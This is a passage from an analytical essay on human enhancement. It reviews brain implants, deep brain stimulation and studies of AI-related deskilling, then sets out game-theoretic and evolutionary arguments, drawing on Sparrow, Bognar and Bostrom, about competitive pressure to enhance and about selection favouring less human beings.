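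Paradromics implanted its device in its first participant, a Michigan woman in her sixties, in June 2026. In September it announced that she had answered open-ended questions and talked to her grandchildren by phone. The announcement includes two answers that the software decoded without a mistake, which is too few to estimate an error rate. The company also found distinct patterns for speech she attempted and speech she only imagined. Kunz and colleagues had already decoded imagined sentences in four people with up to 74% accuracy (*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, 2025).

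China also has several programmes. The Chinese Academy of Sciences announced in June 2025 that a man who had lost all four limbs in an electrical accident was playing chess and racing games using a brain implant after a few weeks' training. By March 2025, the Chinese Institute for Brain Research in Beijing had implanted its Beinao-1 device, which rests on the brain's surface, in three people, and it planned ten more operations that year.

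These numbers are too small to establish long-term safety. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviews reports of neurological and wound complications, effects of stimulation, changes in materials and the loss of functions that participants had come to depend on. Comparing devices is difficult because the groups are small and sometimes overlap, and long-term follow-up is incomplete. Tu concludes that doctors should not treat any of the designs as generally safe. The risk may be well worth taking for someone who can't speak, but a healthy person would be putting a working brain at risk.

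### Has anyone been enhanced?

Nick's 10 bits per second doesn't contradict the claim that no implant has enhanced a healthy person, because he is paralysed. He did slightly better than the average mouse user at a task designed for mouse users, but the people he was compared with can also type, talk and pick up a cup. A healthy person who had the same operation would get a second way to move a cursor.

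Nick's case fits what Erler and Müller (2025), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, call a "therapeutic enhancement". This restores normal functioning by giving someone a capacity that people normally lack, as a vaccine protects health by conferring an immunity nobody is born with. Nick can move a cursor by thought, and he uses this capacity to do something most people do with their fingers. So the boundary between therapy and enhancement is blurred even in today's trials, although nobody has come out of them with an overall advantage over healthy people.

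Hampson and colleagues' *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2018) describes the closest thing to Joan's memory prosthesis. The volunteers had epilepsy and already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories, so that doctors could locate their seizures. The researchers recorded the activity that accompanied successful remembering and then stimulated the hippocampus in similar patterns. Performance on memory tests rose by about 35%. Many people with this kind of epilepsy have impaired memories, so the result does not show that the method would help a healthy brain. The device improved how the hippocampus worked but did not store memories itself.

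Some healthy people use headsets that record brain activity through the scalp, which some companies sell as a way to improve attention. Erler and Müller note doubts about how reliably the headsets measure attention, but some Chinese schools have tried them. The best evidence for a non-invasive interface comes from rehabilitation. Kandu's *BCI Study Published in Stroke* (2026) describes a randomised trial of the company's own product, which detects a stroke patient's intention to move a weak hand and opens or closes the hand for her. After twelve weeks at home, the 37 people using it had improved by 4.5 points more on a standard scale of arm function than the 25 who did ordinary exercises. This kind of integration can be temporary, because the treatment aims to strengthen the patient's own nerve pathways, and if it works well she may eventually stop using the device.

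Several companies want to go beyond therapy. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, announced in January 2026 that it had raised about $250 million from investors including OpenAI. It says it wants to bridge biological and artificial intelligence to extend human ability. It hopes to connect with neurons through molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes in brain tissue. Paradromics says it aims to "restore and enhance human capabilities", and its founder says it is building a conduit between human intention and AI. Musk talks of later versions of Blindsight that would let people see infrared, ultraviolet and radar images.

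These are only plans, and Musk's plans often run late. In March 2025, for example, he said Neuralink would put Blindsight in a person by the end of that year. Talk of merging can also mislead. Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", but the implant only carries signals out of his head, so he still reads a chatbot's answers on a screen.

### Deep brain stimulation and the sense of self

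Deep brain stimulation has a much longer record than the new interfaces. Surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain, usually in the subthalamic nucleus for Parkinson's disease, and connect them to a pulse generator in the chest. The pulses can greatly reduce tremor and stiffness. They also reach circuits involved in mood and motivation, and some patients report changes beyond movement.

For *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease* (2006), Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed 29 people with Parkinson's before and after brain-stimulation surgery. Their movement improved, but 19 of the 29 said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves. One said she felt like a machine. In *Subjectively perceived personality and mood changes associated with subthalamic stimulation* (2015), Lewis and colleagues asked more specifically whether the patient's personality had changed. A year after surgery, 6 of 27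 patients and 10 of the 23 carers who answered thought it had. The difference could mean that patients miss changes in themselves, or that carers are quicker to blame a device.

De Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder for *Becoming more oneself?* (2017). Some felt that the stimulation had given them back a self that the illness had suppressed.

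Philosophers may have made too much of the disturbing cases. In *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* (2021), Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen searched more than 1,500 articles and found that theoretical discussion of changes to personality and identity from deep brain stimulation had grown much faster than the evidence. Papers kept citing the same few memorable interviews. The dispute is partly about method. Open interviews may bring out feelings that a questionnaire would miss, but they may also encourage people to describe ordinary unhappiness dramatically.

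The causes are hard to separate as well. Parkinson's itself can change personality. Doctors usually reduce a patient's medication after surgery, which can cause apathy, and a person who has organised her life around an illness may feel lost when it suddenly eases. Without comparable patients who did not have the operation, a study of 29 people can't show how much of the strangeness came from the pulses.

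Even the lower figures matter to the loss premise, because they suggest that a device installed to fix one function may sometimes change what its owner cares about, and that other people may notice before she does. Doctors can often adjust the settings if she or her family complains, but that would be harder if she had come to like how she had changed.

### Losing skills without surgery

Far more people rely on software than on implants. Krook predicts that relying on software will wear away human skills. Researchers have begun to test this prediction in experiments, and the most widely discussed study concerns doctors.

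Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Nineteen experienced endoscopists did the examinations. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

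The doctors may have looked less carefully once they were used to AI pointing things out. But the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The results give some support to this second explanation, because examinations with AI in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower share than the doctors had found without it a few months earlier. If the AI helped at all, something else had probably changed too, perhaps the mix of patients or the workload.

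Randomized experiments avoid this problem. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different help with mathematics practice. One group had an ordinary chatbot, another had an AI tutor designed to give hints instead of answers, and a third had only books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. All the students then took an exam without AI. The ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group with only books and notes, while the tutor group scored about the same as that group.

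In a study at the AI company Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to learn an unfamiliar programming library, and let half use an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group finished slightly faster, but the difference could have been chance. How people used the assistant seemed to matter, since those who asked it to explain things did much better than those who let it write the code.

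The students and programmers failed to learn something new rather than losing what they already knew. Only the Polish study suggests that experts may lose a skill they already have. For the argument about integration, failing to learn could be the more serious problem, since a generation that never acquired a skill could not go back to it. In Turkey, however, a differently designed tool prevented most of the harm.

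All three studies were short, lasting from an afternoon to a few months, and covered narrow tasks. Someone who is worse at spotting adenomas may be as good as ever at talking to a frightened patient. None of the studies tested whether the skill came back after a few weeks without AI, though it might well, as it does for people who return to a language they haven't spoken for years. Even a permanent loss would not show that anyone wants an implant. Many people have become worse at mental arithmetic since calculators became cheap, without feeling any need to have one implanted.

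### What replacing a brain would take

Restoring a function is often an engineering problem. The goal is clear because healthy people already have the function, and the patient's brain usually retains most of what it needs. With better materials and more practice, companies may fix faults such as threads that pull out, cables that fail and electrodes that stop working.

Adding a function can be an engineering problem too, if the brain can learn to use a new signal. Thomson, Carra and Nicolelis, in *Perceiving invisible light through a somatosensory cortical prosthesis* (2013), gave rats an infrared sensor and sent its output to the part of the cortex that handles touch. After about a month of training, the rats could find infrared sources to get water, so seeing radar may be more plausible than it sounds. But no sensor could supply knowledge or better judgment, and neuroscientists do not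 understand how the brain stores a fact well enough to write one in.

Replacing the brain is harder still, although researchers have made progress on the mapping that uploading would require. In 1986 researchers published the wiring of a roundworm with 302 neurons. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, containing more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion connections. A human brain is over a million times larger than that cube, so scanning one would be an enormous job, but faster microscopes and more computers would make it more feasible.

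Scientists do not yet know how to build a working copy of a brain from a map of its wiring. The worm's wiring diagram was published forty years ago, but researchers still cannot use it to reproduce the worm's full range of behaviour. Results for the fly are more encouraging. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) simulated the fly's neurons in a very simplified form and correctly predicted many of those that help it respond to the taste of sugar. But a wiring diagram leaves out much of the chemistry that changes how neurons respond from one moment to the next, and it does not show how neurons change as the animal learns. Nobody knows how much of this detail a copy of a human mind would need.

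Gradual replacement, which is Joan's route up to her last step, would avoid scanning everything at once, but it would require a device that could take over from a piece of cortex while the surrounding tissue kept working. The device would have to receive signals from thousands or millions of neurons, process them as the missing tissue did, send back the right signals and keep learning for decades. No surgeon has yet replaced even a small part of a person's cortex in this way. For most of the cortex, neuroscientists cannot yet specify what the device would have to compute, so faster chips would not be enough.

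## Why individuals might be driven to enhance themselves

A simple game shows how the pressure premise could hold for someone like Joan. Suppose she and her colleague Mark compete for a bonus worth 10, which goes to whoever does better work and is split if they do equally well. Either can integrate, say by getting an implant, but the money, pain and risk involved subtract 3 from their result. An integrated worker always beats one who isn't, and we assume for now that the implant has no other benefit. In the table, Joan's result comes first.

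| | Mark stays as he is | Mark integrates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Joan stays as she is** | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| **Joan integrates** | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Mark stays as he is, Joan gets 5 by doing the same and 7 by integrating. If he integrates, she gets 2 by integrating too and nothing if she doesn't. Whatever he does, she does better by integrating, and the same is true for him. In this prisoner's dilemma, they both get implants, split the bonus as they would have without them, and each end up 3 worse off.

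The advantage from an enhancement behaves like a positional good, meaning that its value to one person depends on how much of it others have. *Enhancement and Equality* (Bognar, 2012) uses height as an example. Tall people earn more on average, but a therapy that made every child taller would give none of them an advantage. Parents would still pay for it, because a child without it would be at a disadvantage once the others had it. Bognar adds that the cost would hurt poorer parents more, since they have more pressing uses for the money.

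Most enhancements would presumably do some good of their own. A better memory might help Joan in the evenings as well as with tax returns. Let *g* be the gain each integrator gets whatever anyone else does. If both integrate, each ends up with 5 + *g* − 3. When *g* is 1, they get 3 each, which is less than the 5 they would have had if implants had never gone on sale. When *g* is 4, they get 6 each and are better off, as with ordinary progress. The race harms them only if *g* is below 3, but they integrate either way, because a positive *g* adds to the incentive they already had.

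If the cost is *c* instead of 3, Joan integrates when *c* is less than 5 + *g*, and the race leaves her worse off when *c* is more than *g*. When *c* is between *g* and 5 + *g*, she therefore integrates and ends up worse off. The width of this range is half the prize, so people will accept a greater loss when more is at stake, such as when they are competing to keep a job rather than to win a bonus.

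The condition on *g* includes only the runners' gains and losses. If implants let Joan and Mark prepare tax returns faster, their clients may pay less, and those savings could exceed what the two accountants lose. Competition between firms often works this way, and most people don't want it to stop.

The two-person game may also overstate how many people would integrate. Suppose ten people compete for the same bonus of 10, starting with a share of 1 each. If three of them integrate, each gets a third of the bonus and pays 3 for the implant, so they just about break even. A fourth would cut their shares to 2.5, which is less than the implant costs, so the other seven stay as they are and get nothing.

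Bognar finds a similar split in a different way. In his second model, two people get ½ each if neither enhances, 1 and 0 if only one does, and ½(1 − *c*) each if both do, where *c* is a social cost that arises only when enhancement is widespread. If *c* is between 0 and 1, this is again a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is above 1, enhancing when the other person has done so is worse than staying unenhanced, so only one of them enhances. Across a population, each person then enhances with probability 1/*c*, so half do when *c* is 2, and fewer do as *c* rises. Bognar expects the people who enhance to be mostly those who were already better off. Competition could therefore leave a modified elite alongside a poorer majority who are as human as before, and the argument would need a further reason, such as selection between the two populations, to expect that majority to disappear.

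### The enhanced rat race

Joan and Mark make their choice once, but Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, asks what would happen if the devices kept getting better. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. In the not-too-distant future, technology will be able to raise human capacities significantly.
2. The technology will keep improving, at about the pace of consumer electronics.
3. People will be unable to update many of the enhancements they already have.
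4. People with outdated enhancements will lose out to younger people with newer ones, and will mind it.
5. While enhancements are on sale, each person still has good reason to get one.

*Conclusion:* people may rationally want some enhancements banned, even though they would choose them if they could.

The pace of improvement matters a great deal. Sparrow imagines enhancements that look clunky after five years and embarrassing after ten, by which time some may have stopped working because nobody supports them any more. He thinks that if improvement took decades, people might accept falling behind, much as they now accept ageing.

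Enhancements may be harder to update than phones. Parents can choose or edit an embryo only once. Some implants might work well only in a young brain that can learn to use them, which is why doctors prefer to give deaf infants cochlear implants early. Surgery leaves scars and may damage the nerves that a later model would need. The latest model may also cost so much that most people can afford it only once.

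In such a world, Sparrow says, people would be at the height of their powers for only two or three years in their early twenties, instead of the twenty or thirty years they have now. They would work furiously during those years. Afterwards they would keep meeting slightly younger people who could do things they never could, and would regret not having waited for a better enhancement. Refusing enhancement would not help, because a person without any would be even further behind.

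Unlike Sparrow's people, Joan can always upgrade. Sparrow accepts that obsolescence would be nothing to fear if everyone could update their enhancements. But the population becomes more integrated with machines whether or not people can upgrade. If Joan can upgrade every five years during a forty-year career, she plays the game eight times and collects 16, although she and Mark could have had 40 each. If she can't, her own integration stops at the first implant, and the pressure falls on parents, whose children start with a later model. Sparrow worries about what life would be like in this race, which he thinks governments could prevent, but he doesn't predict the end of humanity.

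Many enhancements would benefit people regardless of what others had. Few people would object to an artificial heart whose only effect was a longer healthy life. Danaher, in *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, agrees that rapid obsolescence is a problem but adds that, as Sparrow admits, it doesn't settle the case against enhancement. Erler, in *Are cyborgs the future of humanity?*, considers the fear that people will have to become cyborgs to stay employable, but finds the potential benefits too large to justify blanket opposition.

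Sparrow replies that people who want an enhancement purely for its own sake will still fall behind later cohorts. Someone who expects to live to 110 may resent those who expect to reach 150. This reply seems weak for long life, because the resentment would have to be very bitter to outweigh decades of good health. It is stronger for traits like memory and speed of thought, where much of the benefit may come from being ahead of others.

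Some enhancements might even become more valuable as more people got them, as telephones did. The philosopher Allen Buchanan makes this point about intelligence, since many cleverer people could do things together that a few could not. In the game, this would raise *g* when both players integrate. Sparrow doubts that wider use would always help, because people with different generations of device might be unable to use them together. Bognar says that nobody can tell in advance which effect will be larger, which is surely right for devices that don't exist yet.

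Upgrades might also be reversible. Sparrow finds it hard to believe that people would accept implants that surgeons couldn't safely remove and replace, especially when a portable device could do much of what they do. He offers this as advice to designers, but it is also a reason to doubt the pressure premise. If a pair of glasses gives Joan nearly everything an implant would, the implant's small extra advantage has to justify brain surgery.

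However, removing the hardware would not always reverse the effects of enhancement. Sparrow imagines someone who never learns to read because an implant gives them direct access to the internet. When the manufacturer goes out of business and the implant fails, that person is worse off than if they had never had it.

Employers may not reward integration at all. A firm pays its accountants for finished tax returns and has no reason to care whether they used an implanted computer or one on a desk. *The ethical, legal and social issues of neuroergonomics in the workplace* predicts that employers will press workers to augment themselves, and that some workers will feel compelled to do it anyway to compete with enhanced colleagues or with AI. It cites a survey in which more than 90% of Swiss college students were prepared to try new products that increase IQ. But willingness to try a product doesn't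 show that someone would feel compelled to use it, and the students weren't under pressure from an employer. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* mentions that some American states already ban employers from requiring implants. Such a law would protect a worker from being ordered to get an implant, but not from losing a promotion to someone who chose to get one.

Sparrow later applied his argument to gene editing in *Yesterday's Child*. *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* replies with another objection, that his case depends on speculation about how fast the technology will advance. The record on brain implants so far favours this objection, since Neuralink has fallen far behind Musk's forecasts.

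### Do people feel the pressure?

Pew Research Center published the largest survey on the question in March 2022, with a sample of 10,260 American adults (Vanian, 2022). Asked about a chip that would help them process information faster and more accurately, 78% said they would not want one and 20% said they would. Yet 60% thought most people would feel pressure to get one if such chips became widespread. Roughly as the game would predict, few people wanted the device but many expected it to spread through pressure. But the respondents were guessing about other people, and people often think others are more easily led than themselves.

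When Pew asked whether an off switch would make widespread use of the chips more acceptable, 59% of Americans said it would. Vanian's article misreports this as six in ten Americans being willing to consider an implant they could turn on and off, but people can find someone else's implant acceptable without wanting one themselves.

Newer surveys have found similar reluctance, with large differences between countries. In February 2024 the polling company YouGov asked adults in 17 markets, 500 to 2,002 in each, whether they would consider a brain chip, and 20% said they would (Simeon, 2024, *Computer chip technology*). The figure was 11% in both Britain and the United States and 38% in India, where the sample covered only city dwellers.

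*Community perspectives regarding brain-computer interfaces* (El-Osta, Al Ammouri et al., 2025) surveyed 806 people in the UK, most of them from an online panel and two-thirds of them graduates. If they were completely paralysed, 632 would consider an interface that required surgery. Only 103 would consider one to improve their memory or attention, though 390 would consider a non-surgical device for that purpose. Over half had no opinion on whether people with interfaces would be more productive at work, and a quarter expected them to be, compared with 62% in the American survey. People who don't expect an implant to help their rivals have little reason to feel pressured to get one.

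*Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement* (Grinschgl, Kohlmeier and Neubauer, 2026) reports how willing 203 people in Austria said they would be to use seven enhancement methods, on a scale from 1 to 6. Memory training scored 4.80, drugs 3.11 and brain-machine interfaces 2.31, the lowest of the seven.

None of these researchers report what people would do if half their colleagues had an implant, which is Joan's situation. When nobody has one, refusing doesn't put anyone at a disadvantage. The surveys are better evidence that people are strongly averse to brain surgery, perhaps enough that many would refuse it even if they had to compete with people who had implants.

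Drugs offer a better test, because students can already buy them and their classmates may be taking them. It is unclear how many students do so. Grinschgl and colleagues cite estimates from 2.3% to 55%, mostly for university students. *Predictors of Psychoactive and Nootropic Substance Use Among Romanian University Healthcare Students* found that 362 of 402 students used some kind of cognitive enhancer, but notes that rates depend partly on whether researchers include coffee and food supplements. *Prescribing Practices, Motivations, and Behaviors Contributing to Prescription Stimulant Misuse*, a survey at one medical school, found only five students taking prescription stimulants without a prescription and 29 taking them with one. Of the 256 who took none, 51 had been offered some at least once but either refused or didn't keep taking them.

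Direct encouragement seems fairly uncommon. *Adverse events and safety concerns among university students who misused stimulants* describes 62 students who had used stimulants to study, of whom 42 said nobody had encouraged them and 11 said a college friend had. This doesn't rule out unspoken pressure like that in the game, where Joan feels pressure from seeing Mark's implant, although he never mentions implants to her. The sample is also very small, and the students weren't asked whether they were afraid of falling behind.

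The drugs' effectiveness is also uncertain, according to *Focus on Cognitive Enhancement*, which links their growing popularity to stress and academic pressure. Some researchers cited by Grinschgl and colleagues think that students take them mainly to cope with stress and to feel motivated. If a drug doesn't improve performance, it can't win anyone the bonus, and everyone who takes it ends up worse off. People could still start such a race if each believed that the drug was helping the others.

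Professionals take these drugs too. Franke and colleagues (2013), in *Use of illicit and prescription drugs for cognitive or mood enhancement among surgeons*, surveyed more than 1,100 surgeons at conferences in Germany. In an ordinary anonymous questionnaire, 8.9% admitted having used drugs to improve their thinking. The estimate rose to 19.9% with a technique that uses chance to disguise each person's answer. Surgeons who felt more pressure to perform at work were more likely to have used the drugs, though they may also have been more tired, which could explain the difference.

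In armed forces, the pressure can come from commanders as well as rivals. Emonson and Vanderbeek (1995), in *The use of amphetamines in U.S. Air Force tactical operations during Desert Shield and Storm*, surveyed 464 fighter pilots after the 1991 Gulf War. Of those who flew in Desert Storm, 57% had taken the stimulant dextroamphetamine at least once to fight fatigue, and the share ranged from 3% to 96% across units. Use was heavier in units that flew long patrols. The air force's consent form described taking the drug as voluntary but warned that a commander could find pilots unfit for a mission if they declined it.

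Armies also watch each other. In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded six teams to develop non-surgical brain-computer interfaces for able-bodied soldiers. The next year the French defence ministry's ethics committee approved research on augmenting soldiers, including with implants, partly to preserve France's military edge. A state that fears losing a war has far more at stake than Joan does with her bonus, so by the game's logic it should accept much greater drawbacks. But the pilots' stimulant wore off after the mission and left them no less human than before.

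### What the race would have to cost

Competition of this kind could go on for centuries without endangering humanity. Companies spend fortunes on advertising that largely cancels out their rivals' advertising, and the worst result is wasted money. Joan spends money, endures pain and takes a risk to get her implant. The race would threaten humanity only if it made people give up their human traits and those losses accumulated.

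An implant might dull Joan's affection for her family as a side effect, or change what she cares about, as brain stimulation may have done to some patients with Parkinson's disease. But competition would tend to correct side effects. If a rival company sold an implant that worked equally well without the side effect, Joan and almost everybody else would buy that one.

The hardest losses to avoid would be those where giving something up is what gives people the advantage. Joan needs sleep, and spends evenings with her children and Sundays with her mother. If her rivals give these up and work instead, no better-designed enhancement would let her keep them and work as many hours. The same could be true of boredom, grief or a tendency to daydream, if employers found that people worked better without them. It is unclear how many human traits are like this. Competition might preserve traits that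 are useful at work, such as curiosity and the ability to get on with colleagues.

The losses would then have to build up. Suppose each upgrade removed 3% of what remained of a trait. After the eight upgrades of Joan's career she would still have 78% of it, and after fifty she would have 22%. No career is likely to include fifty upgrades, and Joan's children would be born with the whole trait. The loss would continue past one lifetime only if something passed it on, such as inherited genetic changes, or schools and employers that had adapted to upgraded people.

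Sparrow's example of a person who never learned to read shows how this could happen. One such person is unlucky, but if nearly every child had the implant, schools might stop teaching reading, and after two generations few people might be left who could teach it. A family that wanted to do without implants would then have to give up far more than the implant. People could recover a skill like reading from old recordings, with some effort, but it would be harder to recover a way of life that nobody alive had seen.

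All of this could happen even if *g* were large. People in a wasteful race at least have a reason to complain and look for a way out. If *g* were 20, though, Joan and Mark would both be delighted with every upgrade, and neither would want to stop, even if each one took away a little of something they had valued before the operation. The upgrades could also change how they weighed these losses. If the first implant made Joan care slightly less about her Sundays, she would give them up for a smaller bonus when the next model came out.

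## How selection could favour less human beings over generations

Joan's children start life with every trait that her implants wore away, but selection can remove a trait from a population even if no individual ever loses it. Suppose half the accountants in a town work on Sundays, half don't, and nobody changes their habits. If the Sunday workers earn more, open more offices and train more apprentices in their own ways, then after a few generations almost every accountant in town will work on Sundays, even if they all think the town used to be nicer.

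Selection could favour less human beings whether or not anyone wants it to. People would have to differ in how human they are and pass that difference on (by genes, upbringing or copying), and the less human kind would have to grow in number faster than the other.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi suggests that farming spread this way. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but an acre of farmland supported more people, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over land. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves, and after thousands of years nearly everyone farmed. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future could still turn out well. Farming ended a way of life, but the farmers were as human as the people they displaced.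 In his 2004 paper, Bostrom describes two ways in which selection might make the beings themselves less human.

### Outsourcing and drudgery

Both of Bostrom's scenarios involve uploads. In the first, researchers learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and so earn more, which creates a market for them. Joan, who by now is software, rents an arithmetic module to do her accounts because it is faster than her own, then another to write to her clients. Eventually she hires an executive module, which scans her goals and runs her life according to them. Each rental saves her money but leaves another part of her own mind unused. Bostrom compares uploads who keep doing things for themselves to people who knit their own cardigans, and expects more efficient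 uploads to outcompete them.

This could end with a world of modules and vast assemblies of them, in which nothing resembles a person. Bostrom points out that a multinational company is very complex, yet hardly anyone thinks it feels anything beyond what its staff feel. Similarly, a surgeon who removes a small piece of brain that causes seizures does not wrong the piece. If everything in the future were like the company or the piece of brain, there could be enormous wealth and "nobody there to benefit from it".

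Outsourcing arithmetic doesn't make anyone less conscious, as half a century of pocket calculators has shown. The scenario requires that the rest of Joan's mind, including the part that is pleased when the accounts are finished, eventually becomes a disadvantage against rivals who do without it. It also requires modules from different sources to work well together, and Bostrom admits that they may not. If a mathematics module has to fit a particular language module, and both have to fit a particular executive module, the most efficient package might be about as large as a human mind. He mentions, but does not review, the economic literature that began with Ronald Coase's 1937 article on why firms exist. Firms do many tasks in-house because it costs money to find suppliers, agree terms and check the work, and the same costs might keep some minds whole. Bostrom replies that human-type minds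 may be the best design only for minds made of living neurons, which nobody can copy or plug into another brain.

In the second scenario the workers stay conscious but have nothing to live for. People enjoy jokes, love, games, dancing and looking after children because the disposition to do these things helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce. That disposition might not help in future. Bostrom imagines that the fittest beings might do only "non-stop high-intensity drudgery" to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

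Such workers would not necessarily be unhappy. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, argues that we can't find out how they would feel by imagining ourselves in their place. Their owners could adjust an upload's mood directly and would choose the most productive one. If that was joyful eagerness, the workers might be extremely happy. If it was an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes, they would be miserable, and their owners would lose money by cheering them up. Joan would lose her Sundays in either case. People in worldwide surveys rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, but Bostrom thinks we can infer little from this about minds whose owners choose their moods for profit.

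### Why copying would remove today's slack

Most people in rich countries live nothing like this, which Bostrom attributes to an "evolutionary disequilibrium". A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks whenever he could, but very few men want that. People evolved a desire for sex and a fondness for children, which used to be enough to make them reproduce, but contraception has since separated sex from having children. Biology also slows population growth, because a couple can have only about one child a year and a child takes about fifteen years to mature. The economy has therefore grown faster than the population for a long time, and average incomes have risen far above subsistence. This surplus gives people slack, or room to do things that don't help them compete.

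An uploaded mind could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would already be an adult, so a population of uploads might double in days or less. No economy could keep up with that for long. Even settling space at the speed of light would increase resources only polynomially, while the population could grow exponentially.

Suppose running an upload costs 7 a week and a day's work pays 3. Joan covers her costs by working three days a week. But every new copy makes a profit, so people make more copies, and the extra workers push the daily wage down to 1. An upload then has to work all seven days to cover its costs. Joan, who still takes Sundays off, earns 6 and can't afford to keep running.

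Wages would fall even if most uploads refused to copy themselves. Bostrom thinks we can safely assume that at least some people alive today would upload, make many copies and give up leisure if it helped them multiply. Their copies would be just as willing, and would soon be the majority. A government that guaranteed every copy an income without limiting copying would quickly go bankrupt.

Assadi gives two reasons why slack might disappear even if nobody ever uploads. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per head must eventually stop growing, and population growth could then bring it down to subsistence. Rapid technological change may also be protecting inefficient customs now, because practices that suit one period go out of date before they spread everywhere. If technology stopped changing, selection would have time to remove those customs. The whole process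 could take centuries. Uploads might go through it in months, but nobody knows how to build the technology for uploading.

Bostrom considers whether either scenario is the default course of evolution and writes that "we have no strong reason either for or against this assumption". He also explains that the long rise from simple cells to human culture should not reassure us, because we would see such a history whether evolution usually goes well or almost never does. Even if life dies out on 99.9% of the planets where it begins before anyone evolves who can wonder about its origins, observers on the remaining planets would still look back on a long history of progress. This removes one reason for optimism but does not give a reason for pessimism.

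### What Spiegelman's RNA lost

Sotala's comparison with a virus's genetic material, in *Technology will destroy human nature*, comes from an experiment by Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), described in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*. They put the RNA of a virus that infects bacteria into a test tube with raw materials and the enzyme that copies it. After twenty minutes they moved a small sample to a fresh tube, and they made 74 such transfers in all. They gradually shortened the wait to five minutes, which favoured the strands that finished copying first.

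In a cell, the virus needs genes for its protein coat and for part of the copying enzyme. In the tube it needed no coat, and the experimenters supplied the enzyme, so those genes only slowed its copying. After the fourth transfer, the tubes produced no more infectious RNA. By the 74th, the RNA had lost 83% of its length and was producing new strands 15 times as fast as the original.

Sotala says the RNA shrank from 4,500 bases to 220 in 74 generations, which would be a loss of 95%. Neither base count appears in the 1967 paper, and a loss of 83% from 4,500 would leave about 765. The figure of 220 may come from another RNA of about that length, which Spiegelman's laboratory sequenced in the 1970s. The 74 steps were transfers, each involving several generations. Mills and colleagues carried over 0.02 of the 0.25 millilitres in each tube, so the RNA had to multiply about twelvefold between transfers,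 or more than three doublings, to avoid being diluted away. The correct figures are less dramatic but support the same analogy.

Sotala thinks many human traits, like the gene for the virus's coat, last only while conditions require them. People have separate minds, for example, because nobody can connect one brain to another. If technology removed that limit, groups that merged into a single mind might coordinate so well that separate individuals could not compete.

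The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the RNA depended on the experimenters. It could no longer make a virus, and it couldn't copy itself unless someone provided the enzyme. A being reduced to accounting alone would likewise depend on others to supply electricity, enforce contracts and want accounts. A whole population has to supply these things for itself, so selection would preserve whatever traits it needed to do so, which might include many that seem useless for accounting.

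Unlike RNA, people can also plan. Someone who noticed that each generation mourned its dead a little less could teach her grandchildren to mourn, or campaign for laws to protect people who take time off for it. Uploads could check every copy against the original before running it, which would almost eliminate random mutations. Bostrom agrees this would be possible but does not think it would be enough. New variants would still arise when uploads learned, enhanced themselves or combined modules in new ways. People also differ already, and those with the most competitive preferences would multiply even if every copy were perfect.

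Foresight can speed up the process. Bostrom notes that those who expect to be outcompeted may cut back on what they enjoy before any rival overtakes them. Joan, for example, might give up her Sundays because she has read an article about what accountants will have to do in ten years.

### Extinction or a shrinking share

Selection can make a group insignificant without making it poorer. Suppose unmodified people hold 99% of the world's resources and modified people hold 1%. If the unmodified group's resources grow continuously at 1% a year and the modified group's at 3%, then after *t* years the unmodified have 99*e*^(−0.02*t*) times as much as the modified. The two groups are equal when *e*^(0.02*t*) = 99, so *t* = ln 99 / 0.02, or about 230 years. After about 460 years, the unmodified hold 1% and the modified hold 99%.

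| | Start | After about 230 years | After about 460 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified people's resources | 99 | 985 | 9,801 |
| Modified people's resources | 1 | 985 | 970,299 |
| Unmodified people's share | 99% | 50% | 1% |

By the end, unmodified people have 99 times as much as they started with. If their numbers haven't grown too quickly, they may be far richer than anyone alive today and have as much free time as they want.

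In Bostrom's 2002 paper, hobbyists either died out or kept what they had and shrank as a share of the whole. His 2004 paper treats these as two senses in which one type of being can outcompete another. The table shows the second sense, in which humanity still exists. Bostrom nevertheless calls this outcome a disaster for "eudaemonic agents", beings that keep consciousness and pursue activities worth doing for their own sake. He reasons that their rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. Agreeing with him requires counting a missed opportunity as a loss even when everyone who might have taken it is doing well.

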